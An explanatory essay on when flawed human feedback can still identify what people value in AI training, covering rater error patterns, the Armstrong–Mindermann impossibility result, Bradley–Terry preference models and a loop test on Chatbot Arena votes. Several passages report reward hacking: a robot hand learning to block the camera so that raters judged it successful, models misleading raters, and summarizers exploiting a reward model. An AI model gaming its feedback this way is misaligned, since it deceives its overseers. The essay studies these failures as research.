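# What Must Be True of Human Error for Flawed Human Feedback to Guide AI Training

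## When flawed feedback still carries information

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, on human judgment. People mark which of a model's outputs they think are correct or better, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what they approved. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers who use it don't have to write a formula for a good answer, which nobody knows how to do for most tasks. But people get tired, overlook things, are swayed by confident prose and sometimes face questions that are too hard for them, so some of their judgments are wrong.

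Human feedback can be useful even when it contains mistakes. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is still useful to someone who knows the size of the error, and a jittery one is still useful to someone who averages several readings. But a thermometer is hard to correct when nobody knows what kind of fault it has, and human feedback is in roughly that position. Every proposal for training on it assumes something about how people make mistakes, such as that they rarely make them or that one person's mistakes are independent of another's. If the assumption is false, the proposal can fail no matter how much feedback its developers collect.

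### Four ways to use human judgment

In reward learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF, an algorithm infers a scoring rule from people's ratings or comparisons. For example, in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters saw two summaries of a Reddit post and picked the one they thought was better. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these picks, so the number it gives each summary is based on the raters' judgments. OpenAI then trained a language model to write summaries that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

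Debate requires less of the human. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which one won. Training rewards the winner. One hopes to infer the correct answer from the verdict, including on questions the judge could not have settled alone.

In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model trains on labels from a weaker supervisor, some of which are wrong. Where the labels are wrong, the correct answers have to come from the strong model, which may already have enough knowledge to learn the intended task without copying the supervisor's mistakes.

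Recursive oversight is meant for work that is too long or difficult for a person to check unaided. People judge smaller pieces of the work, or judge with the help of AI tools, and the method infers an evaluation of the whole from their judgments. OpenAI sketched this idea at the end of its summarization work, proposing to give people tools that help them evaluate and to use human feedback to improve those tools too.

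### How feedback fails, and the pattern that failure leaves

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) listed ways that human feedback goes wrong. Some raters want the wrong things, or come from a pool that doesn't resemble the people the model will serve. Some make mistakes because they lack time or attention. Others can't see what they need to judge. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera instead, because raters couldn't tell the difference in a flat image. Even raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A model can also learn to mislead its raters.

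The list sorts failures by cause, but for a learner, the pattern a failure leaves in the data matters more. Tiredness and a blind spot can produce the same number of wrong labels, yet a learner can often recover from errors caused by tiredness and not at all from those caused by a blind spot.

Every case can be described by a target, a feedback process and the feedback itself. The target, t, is what training is meant to recover, either the correct answer or the value people would place on an output after full consideration. The feedback process, F, is the rule that turns the target into labels, choices or answers, and it includes an unknown error pattern, e. The learner receives only the feedback. F(t, e) is the feedback that the target and the error pattern would jointly produce if people went on answering forever. With enough feedback, the learner can estimate F(t, e) as closely as needed,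 but the aim is to recover t.

Econometricians have long had terms for this kind of problem. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls two values of an unknown quantity observationally equivalent if both are compatible with everything one could learn from unlimited data, and calls the quantity identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent. In the template, the pairs (t, e) and (t′, e′) are observationally equivalent when F(t, e) = F(t′, e′). Both pairs then explain the feedback perfectly, so no amount of feedback can distinguish them.

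Training does not require identifiability in the strict sense. Doubling every number in a scoring rule does not change which behaviour scores best, so nobody needs to know which version is the true one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) allow for such differences. They write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would generate and g(R) for what one wants to compute from R, such as the best course of action. The data suffice if every R′ with f(R′) = f(R) also has g(R′) = g(R). In this sense, a reward function is identifiable if unlimited feedback would determine it up to differences that do not affect the decision.

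An assumption about human error rules out some pairs of target and error pattern without adding data. It is sufficient if all the remaining pairs that fit the feedback lead to the same decision. Learning human values provably requires some assumption of this kind.

### A thousand labels, a hundred of them wrong

Suppose raters label each of 1,000 summaries yes or no for whether it is faithful to the source text. The summaries fall into ten recognizable types of 100 each, and all summaries of the same type have the same right answer. For example, one type consists of summaries that get a figure wrong, so the right answer for all of them is no. The right answer is yes for five types and no for the other five. The raters get 100 labels wrong.

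If the errors fall at random, each type of summary gets about 10 of them, usually between 4 and 16. The feedback on each type is then split by something like 91 to 9 or 88 to 12. A learner that can tell the types apart and follows the majority for each one will be right about all 1,000 summaries, which makes it more accurate than the people who gave the feedback.

The result is different if all 100 errors fall on one type of summary. Suppose the raters never check figures, so they pass all 100 summaries that get a figure wrong, and their other 900 labels are correct. The labels within each of the ten types then agree, and the learner copies them. It is right about 900 summaries and wrong about 100, and it will misjudge every new summary that gets a figure wrong. If the developers collect 10,000 labels instead, 1,000 will be wrong, all on that same type.

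Both sets of labels are 90% accurate, but they differ in the kind of error they contain, which matters more than the accuracy figure. The first set has random errors, which vary from one judgment to the next and shrink when one averages judgments. The second has systematic errors, which repeat on the same kind of question and remain after averaging. Because the second set's raters never disagree on questions of the same type, a developer who judged quality by consistency would choose it over the first.

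Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that errors centred on the truth average out as labels accumulate, but errors biased in a common direction do not, even if each rater errs independently of the others. If a thousand raters each add their own random error plus the same five points, their average will be about five points off. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions push raters' preferences in a shared direction and propose an audit to test this. They have no data yet, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

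Real feedback contains both sorts of error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where the same person had scored very similar material more than once. Scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20% of such pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These scores look random, and if all the inconsistency were random, averaging would remove it. But in the dataset on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent judgments therefore scattered around a different centre from the consistent ones. These results don't show which centre is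 nearer the target. The consistent raters could be consistently overcautious, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would make a better reward model.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a plainer case of systematic preference. Raters preferred summaries made of sentences copied whole from the source, so the models learned to copy.

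### Why the learner may side with the majority

In the scattered case, the learner went with the majority answer in each split, though nothing in the labels justified that. A split of 90 yes to 10 no fits a type whose right answer is yes and whose raters err 10% of the time, but it fits equally well a type whose right answer is no and whose raters err 90% of the time. If all 1,000 true answers were reversed, the same labels would contain 900 errors instead of 100. Collecting more labels would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same 90 to 10 split.

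*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) states the assumption that rules out the reversed explanation. The share of "yes" labels that are wrong and the share of "no" labels that are wrong must add up to less than one. If the scattered errors divide evenly between the two answers, the first explanation gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which meets the condition, while the reversed one gives 1.8, which does not. Most readers will have already rejected the reversed explanation, but they did so by assuming that raters are usually right, which the labels alone don't establish. That assumption can be wrong on questions where a popular misconception prevails, because most people then give the wrong answer.

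It isn't sufficient on its own, either, because the learner also assumed that the right answer is the same throughout a type. Without that assumption, the ten stray labels might mark ten genuine exceptions, and the raters might have made no mistakes. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) work through the algebra of this ambiguity in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*. If a little of one class is mixed into the description of the other and the error rates are adjusted to compensate, the predicted labels stay the same. Blanchard and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by requiring that neither class contain a hidden portion of the other, which amounts to attributing as much of the mixture as possible to rater error. Zhang and colleagues instead restrict the mathematical form of the link between a question's features and its true answer. Both groups also assume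 that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer, which isn't the case when raters never check figures.

With those raters, it doesn't help the learner much to believe that most labels are right. Suppose the learner also knows that at most 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and that the right answer never varies within a type. Because the labels within each type are unanimous, eleven explanations remain possible: either all the labels are right, or all the labels for one of the ten types are wrong. Economists call this partial identification, and in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues for reporting every remaining explanation instead of choosing one. The full set has some value here because it shows that a learner that copies the labels will be wrong about at most 100 summaries, although the learner can't find out which ones.

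### Identifying, estimating and optimizing

A target is identifiable if unlimited feedback would be enough to determine it. How much feedback it takes to find the target in practice is a separate question, and so is whether the result holds up once a developer trains a model to score well on it. People often conflate these questions by treating more data as the remedy for all "noisy data". Manski explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, while more of the same kind of data does nothing for an identification problem. For example, a few summaries with independently verified answers would expose the raters who never check figures, which another million of their labels would not do.

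When the target is identifiable, noise can increase the amount of data needed modestly or enormously. Blanchard and colleagues show that training directly on corrupted labels usually suffices, given more data, if each question has a definite right answer, labels flip at the same rate in both directions, and the aim is to make few mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder case, in which a learner imitates an expert through a task of many steps and noise replaces the expert's action at each step with some fixed probability. The learner knows that probability and what the noise looks like, so the clean expert is recoverable in principle. But if the learner has only fixed recordings, the worst-case data requirement grows by a factor of (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the noise rate and H is the number of steps. At 10% noise, that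 factor is about 3.5 for a ten-step task and about 46,000 for a hundred-step task. A learner that can act and ask the noisy expert for advice as it goes avoids this exponential growth.

If the learner does not know the noise, the clean expert may not be identifiable. Sriraman and colleagues restore identifiability by assuming that the expert has one right action at each step and that no single wrong action appears as often as the right one. This is a version of the assumption that errors are in the minority, adapted to choices with many options.

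A feedback signal that looks accurate enough can become unreliable once a model is optimized against it. In the thousand-label example, the learned rule is wrong about a tenth of the summaries. If a model is trained to earn a "yes" from that rule, and summaries with invented figures are easier to write than faithful ones, training will push the model to write mostly summaries with invented figures. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where a reward model did well on the kinds of summaries it had trained on, but human raters eventually found the summaries getting worse as the company optimized harder against it.

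A milder effect in the same project is harder to classify. The raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% after a correction for length. OpenAI notes that the best length depends on what a summary is for, so the raters may have valued the extra detail. But they may also have mistaken length for quality, and their choices would look the same in either case.

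## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Watching OpenAI's raters for longer, and in more situations, can't in general show why they preferred longer summaries. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a record of what a person would do in every situation is compatible with every possible set of values.

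Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy, π, a rule giving the action the person would take in each situation. Two things that can't be observed directly produce this policy. The reward, R, scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A person is then a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. In the terms used so far, R is the target, p is the error pattern and π is the feedback.

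Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the learner, in which it knows the person's entire policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward.

Some ambiguities about rewards are harmless, such as whether all the rewards are doubled, and more observation resolves others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant. But such proofs require a known rule for how the agent turns rewards into choices. Without one, a second environment only adds more behaviour to π, and the theorem still applies.

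### Five explanations of an umbrella

An ordinary habit can illustrate a planner that ignores its input. Suppose Nadia takes an umbrella when rain is forecast, except on mornings when she is late, and then she gets wet. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry and that hurrying makes her forgetful. Call this explanation (p, R). Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour equally well.

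One explanation combines the indifferent planner p_π, which outputs π for every reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. In this explanation, Nadia acts as she does without wanting anything.

Another uses the greedy planner p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward R_π is 1 for whatever Nadia would do in a given situation and 0 for everything else. Her actual choice always scores highest, so p_g(R_π) = π. Under this explanation, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including leaving the umbrella behind when she is late.

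The last pair reverses both the planner and the reward. The anti-greedy planner −p_g takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives −1 to whatever Nadia does and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, Nadia always picks the action she hates most.

The same reversal works on the sensible explanation. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so Nadia's behaviour also fits the explanation that she wants to get wet but is so bad at it that she succeeds only when she is late.

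All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but they would lead an AI assistant to treat her very differently.

| Explanation | What Nadia wants | What an assistant acting on that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | To stay dry | Hand her the umbrella on rainy mornings, especially when she is late |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does | Preserve her habits, including the forgetting |
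| (−p_g, −R_π) | To do anything except what she does | Stop her taking the umbrella when she reaches for it |
| (−p, −R) | To get wet | Hide the umbrella |

### Why the simplest explanation may be a bad one

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and four of these five look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler theories doesn't reliably rule out those four. They measure a theory's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

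If a pair (p, R) explains Nadia's behaviour, running p on R produces π. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for π with one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much shorter than π itself. A program for π can also be turned into each degenerate pair with a few more instructions. For R_π, the instruction is "return 1 if the action matches π, otherwise 0". The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible. The pair (−p, −R) is about as short as (p, R), because it only adds two minus signs.

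How much these instructions add depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting a pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own reversal, never adds more than c to its length. In such a language, the three degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest pair that fits, and the lengths of (−p, −R) and (p, R) differ by at most c. One could invent a language in which Nadia's true pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Choosing the shortest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the language's designer already knew it. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The argument for a small c is that all these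 conversions take only a few lines in ordinary languages.

Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Penalizing slow programs does not disadvantage the indifferent planner, because it runs about as fast as π. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but one can still meet the requirement by dividing the situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair for each.

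The weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that a realistic planner must include the size of every bias in every situation. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of someone's social security number changes what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But if Nadia's behaviour comes from a planner working on values, the shortest program for π might contain both, however long they are. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they are built on top of π. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair must carry extra information, since π doesn't mark which actions are mistakes, but how much extra is an open question.

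The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Two minus signs that cancel are harmless in physics because physicists use the whole theory to make predictions. But a developer who wants an AI to do better than Nadia keeps R and discards p, which removes one minus sign and leaves the other on R.

### What an agent risks by acting on the inferred reward

The possible damage is large. The regret of an AI's policy σ under a reward R, written Reg(σ, R), is how much less it achieves than the best policy for R would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which says that for every σ,

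max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × (max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)).

Whatever the AI does, at least one reward that fits the human's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. Suppose an assistant can hand Nadia the umbrella or hide it, and the right choice is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0. Committing to either choice risks losing the full point, while flipping a coin loses half a point on average, whether she wants to stay dry or get wet. No strategy has a better worst case, because anything the assistant gains under one reward it loses under the reversed one.

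This is a worst-case bound, not a prediction that assistants will hide umbrellas. People rightly dismiss the reversed explanation, but their reasons must come from something other than Nadia's behaviour.

An AI that only imitates people avoids the problem, since it needs only π. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and must produce a reasonable account of what the human wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open. A perfect model of behaviour is enough for perfect mimicry, but to go further a system must know which parts of the behaviour to discard, so Christiano called the error model "the main affair".

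Christiano allowed that the approach works in narrow domains such as driving, where one can assume people are nearly rational and make simple errors. That assumption is much less plausible for designing a city or running a company. Christiano also doubted that there is always a good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. If there isn't, the learner has no definite target to recover.

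### Assumptions that favour one explanation

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. For example, almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than the expression of a value. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share what they call normative assumptions. Armstrong's later post *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that distinguish between two planner-reward pairs with the same policy. Observing behaviour cannot confirm or refute them, so Armstrong treats them as part of the definition of a person's reward, not as a method for discovering it.

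If we asked Nadia whether she likes getting wet, her answer would be another action, and we could explain it away like any other by choosing a suitable planner. It would be evidence about her values only if we assumed that what people say about their values is usually true. Armstrong considers a version of this assumption, that expressions of regret reveal what people really want. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and would be happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. The assumption then implies that they prefer the sword. It is less reliable when the gift comes from a beloved but formal relative who is standing there. We could add exceptions for politeness, but someone has to decide what they are, and people don't fully agree about such things. When psychologists asked people what the rational choice was in a well-known gambling puzzle, they got different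 answers, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument.

A normative assumption can also concern what goes on inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a strong hand. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and the call fits either. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she seems to want Bob to win. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, another of Armstrong's posts, generalizes the idea with a short program that could search an agent's code for a part that scores outcomes and a part that chooses actions by those scores. We would then have to assume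 that the scoring part, if found, represents what the agent values. Brains have no labelled variables, though, and Armstrong says that this simple program would find nothing in one.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) learned a model of planning from tasks whose goals they knew, then used it to infer the goals of other tasks. This method assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks and that the researcher knows what they want in some of them. The first assumption isn't enough alone, because someone could consistently pursue the opposite of their goals. Knowing some of those goals lets the researcher detect this.

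The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids with a few rewarding or harmful squares. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and some gave in to temptation. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average, compared with 79.7% when the network instead assumed that demonstrators chose better actions more often, and 67.0% when it assumed they were perfectly rational.

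A second method used no known rewards. It began with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted it to fit the demonstrators, in effect assuming that people are close to rational. It earned about 86%, but only 2.6% without the rational starting point, so nearly all of its success depended on that assumption.

The learned planner was also less accurate than an exact planning algorithm. With an unbiased demonstrator, the exact algorithm led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, against 86.9% for the learned planner. No real people took part, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different kinds of task, in which case a planner learned on one kind would mislead on another. Knowing the goals of some tasks also requires someone to judge what people wanted, and that judgement is itself a normative assumption.

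### People who are still learning

Those proposals treat the person's planner as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the person improves, like a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. In one version the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average reward they miss per choice falls towards zero as they make more choices. This rules out the reversed explanation whenever the options differ in value, because someone who keeps getting better at pursuing R can't also be getting better at pursuing −R.

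Under this assumption, an AI can find good actions by simply predicting that the person's favourite option is whatever they chose last. An AI acting on that prediction repeats the person's choices one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is therefore at most 1 more than the person's regret bound.

The method reveals little else about what the person wants, and no other method is guaranteed to reveal more. Someone who picks the first option every time may care only about that option or may like all the options equally. An AI would need to know which if the first option ran out. To recover the full set of values, Abdel Sadek and colleagues add the stronger assumptions that the person's estimates of value converge on the truth and that the person keeps choosing inferior options at rates that reflect those estimates in a known way. The observer can then infer the values,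 up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each option.

However, people don't always improve with experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a user with confirmation bias who chooses repeatedly between options that succeed or fail. The more confident the user is in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on the user's initial beliefs, the user has some chance of choosing an inferior option forever. The missed reward then grows in proportion to T, which violates the no-regret assumption, and an AI that copies the user's last choice copies the mistake.

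Their second result concerns a user who misreads outcomes at a fixed rate. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the user misreads each outcome with probability 80%. The options then appear to succeed 32% and 56% of the time, so the user comes to favour the worse one. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs would produce exactly the same distribution of choices, over any length of time, if the true rates were 32% and 56%. An observer who knew the true rates could tell the two users apart, but Biechy and colleagues assume that the observer sees only the choices.

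One proposed test for confirmation bias is to intervene so that a user's favoured option fails many times in a row, then see whether the user abandons it. An unbiased user eventually will, while a sufficiently confident biased user will probably keep choosing it. The test can't detect every fixed misperception, because a user who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure will respond to a run of failures just as an unbiased user would.

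## Choices that become more likely as value rises

Developers who train reward models on comparisons seldom study the mistakes their raters make. They usually assume that the better one output is than another, the more likely a rater is to choose it. Raters who behave this way still make mistakes, but mostly when the outputs are close in value.

AI researchers call such a rater Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational. The rater chooses output y with a probability proportional to exp(βr(y)), where r(y) is the value of y and β, the rationality parameter, is zero or higher. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and as β grows the rater picks the best output almost every time. For two outputs the rule becomes

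P(y¹ preferred to y⁰) = σ(β(r(y¹) − r(y⁰))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model (1952), P(y¹ preferred to y⁰) = σ(r(y¹) − r(y⁰)), which RLHF developers typically use to fit reward models. Two equally good outputs are each preferred half the time. An output that is better by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, rising to about 88% if it is better by 2 and 95% if it is better by 3.

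In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this rule fixes the planner and leaves only the reward unknown. Choices can refute the rule, but they can't show that r is what the rater values.

### Why errors help

The rule is easiest to work with in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). For a Boltzmann-rational rater, the log-odds of a choice equal β times the gap in value. Suppose summary A beats B in 90% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%. The log-odds are about 2.2 and 0.4, so the gap in value between A and B is more than five times the gap between B and C. We can also add the two log-odds to predict that A would beat C about 93% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

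Raters who never made mistakes would reveal less. They would always choose A over B and B over C, which would show the order of the three responses but not how far apart they are in value. Training needs those distances because it maximizes average reward. A model that writes A half the time and C half the time does better on average than one that always writes B only if A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C, and the raters' errors are the only evidence of which lead is larger.

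Unlimited comparisons determine r up to an added constant, because the formula uses only differences in reward. Choice probabilities are also the same for β = 2 as for β = 1 with every reward doubled, so developers treat β as part of the scale of r. Both ambiguities are harmless, so the reward is identifiable.

This holds only if the comparisons link all the outputs together. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore defines identifiability relative to the graph of items that raters compared. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if raters compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, the data can't determine how a good poem's score should relate to a good program's.

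### Close calls and hidden differences

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 50–50 split means that two outputs are equally good. But raters also split evenly when one output is much better and they can't tell. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The second kind worries people who work on AI safety because it includes comparisons where a fluent answer has a subtle flaw.

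Xing replaces the usual formula with

log-odds = η + βΔ.

Δ, the target, is the difference in value that the rater would see after considering everything relevant. β is now the attention the rater gives to that difference, which can vary between pairs. η is a default preference for one output, for reasons such as its position on the screen or its confident tone. The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only when it is worth the effort. The harder a difference is to check, the smaller β becomes.

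Low attention increases the number of labels needed, even when the learner is given the exact level of attention, β. Suppose the learner is also told that there are no defaults and that one output is better by δ, and it must identify that output with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound implies that it needs at least 3.24/(βδ)² labels, which is 324 if βδ is 0.1 and 32,400 if βδ is 0.01. A tenfold drop in attention multiplies this minimum by a hundred, and at β = 0 no number of labels is enough.

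### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Attention that is the same for every pair is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. Uneven attention can leave no set of scores that reproduces the raters' choices. Xing's test for this takes any loop of compared outputs, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, and adds up the log-odds that each output beats the next. If scores explain the choices, the differences between scores cancel around the loop and the total is zero. Conversely, if the total is zero for every loop, some set of scores fits the choices exactly.

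Xing's example has three outputs, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. The rater pays a lot of attention to the difference between B and C and little to the other two differences. For instance, C may lack a paragraph. This is obvious next to B, which has the same layout, but not next to A. The numbers below are for one strength of the effect.

| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Raters choosing the better output | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
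|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |

Most raters choose the better output in every pair. But the total round the loop is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 rather than zero, so no scores fit exactly. If raters see each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B above A, although A is the best output and beats B in the data. B scores higher because raters could easily see what was wrong with C only when they compared C with B.

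The ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. Xing shows that when the log-odds are small, fitting the model amounts to weighted least squares, with each pair weighted by that frequency. In this example, A would rank first if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the schedule of comparisons, even if raters' values and attention stayed the same.

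A more flexible model can't recover the true values, as Xing proves in one line. For any scores v and any attention levels β, the formula predicts the observed choices perfectly if the default for each pair of outputs i and j is set to η = log-odds − β(vᵢ − vⱼ). The observed choices are therefore equally compatible with all these combinations of reward, attention and defaults.

If the learner can assume that there are no defaults, it can take the majority choice in each pair as the better output. In the example, the three majorities then give the right order, which the Bradley–Terry fit gets wrong. The sizes of the gaps remain unknown, and an even split doesn't show which output is better, because attention may have been zero.

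Ratings can pass the loop test even when raters reward something other than value. If raters have a fixed liking for concise answers, each answer gets a bonus for its brevity. These bonuses cancel around every loop, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but its scores mix value with brevity.

### The test on real votes

Xing applied the loop test to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots. Xing excluded ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots.

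In these votes, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds runs in loops, which no set of scores can produce. Chance alone produces some of this variation, so Xing simulated votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in less than 1% of the simulations. The Bradley–Terry model therefore does not fit these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. Describing the votes with the best scores loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for chance. For comparison, a vote with an even split carries one bit.

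The cause of the loops is less clear. Coding prompts, where quality takes effort to judge, had the largest excess, but too few votes to be conclusive. Mathematical prompts had no excess. The votes also pool many people and many kinds of question, and Xing acknowledges that pooling can create loops by itself. When ties counted as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06. The misfit is small, but that isn't very reassuring, because this test can't detect a shared liking for long or confident replies.

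Xing suggests recording more than the choice. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was than the other (0.0001 bits per judgment), while their response times carried more (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times might help distinguish options that are nearly equal from options whose difference is hidden. But tilted bars are in plain view, and someone who overlooks an invented figure may answer just as quickly as someone would if there were no invented figure.

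### How much a small modelling error matters

Real people are unlikely to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, so it matters how much their deviations distort the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour can tolerate many kinds of misspecification, while one that makes the older assumption that people always act optimally can tolerate none.

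In a later, less encouraging analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model except that they click at random 1% of the time. A learner that ignores these random clicks will infer a reward gap of 0.99 where the true gap is 1, which is harmless. But where the true gap is 10, it will infer a gap of about 5.3, because the random clicks limit how often the better output can win. The learner still ranks outcomes correctly, but it badly underestimates how much better or worse extreme outcomes are than ordinary ones.

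Researchers also disagree about what raters are comparing. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) calls an accurate model of people's decision process critical for learning rewards. It cites work by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan on sensitivity to misspecified human models, and by Knox and colleagues on models of human preference. One question in this area is whether people judge outcomes or decisions. For example, a rater might compare two video clips of driving. In the first, the driver takes a sensible route and meets unexpected traffic. In the second, the driver runs a red light and arrives early. The rater may prefer the second clip if judging outcomes, but will prefer the first if judging decisions.

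If raters judge decisions, their choices reflect how far each action fell short of the best one available, which researchers call the action's advantage. A learner that assumes raters judge outcomes will treat those shortfalls as the reward. *Learning optimal advantage from preferences and mistaking it for reward* (Knox et al., 2024) examines this mistake.

### Trusting some comparisons less than others

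Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but give each comparison its own β. They ask a language model to estimate the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring or the sunk cost fallacy. They set β = σ(k(θ − D)), where θ is the value of D around which β falls and k controls how sharply it falls. A choice with D well above θ gets a β near 0 and hardly affects the reward model.

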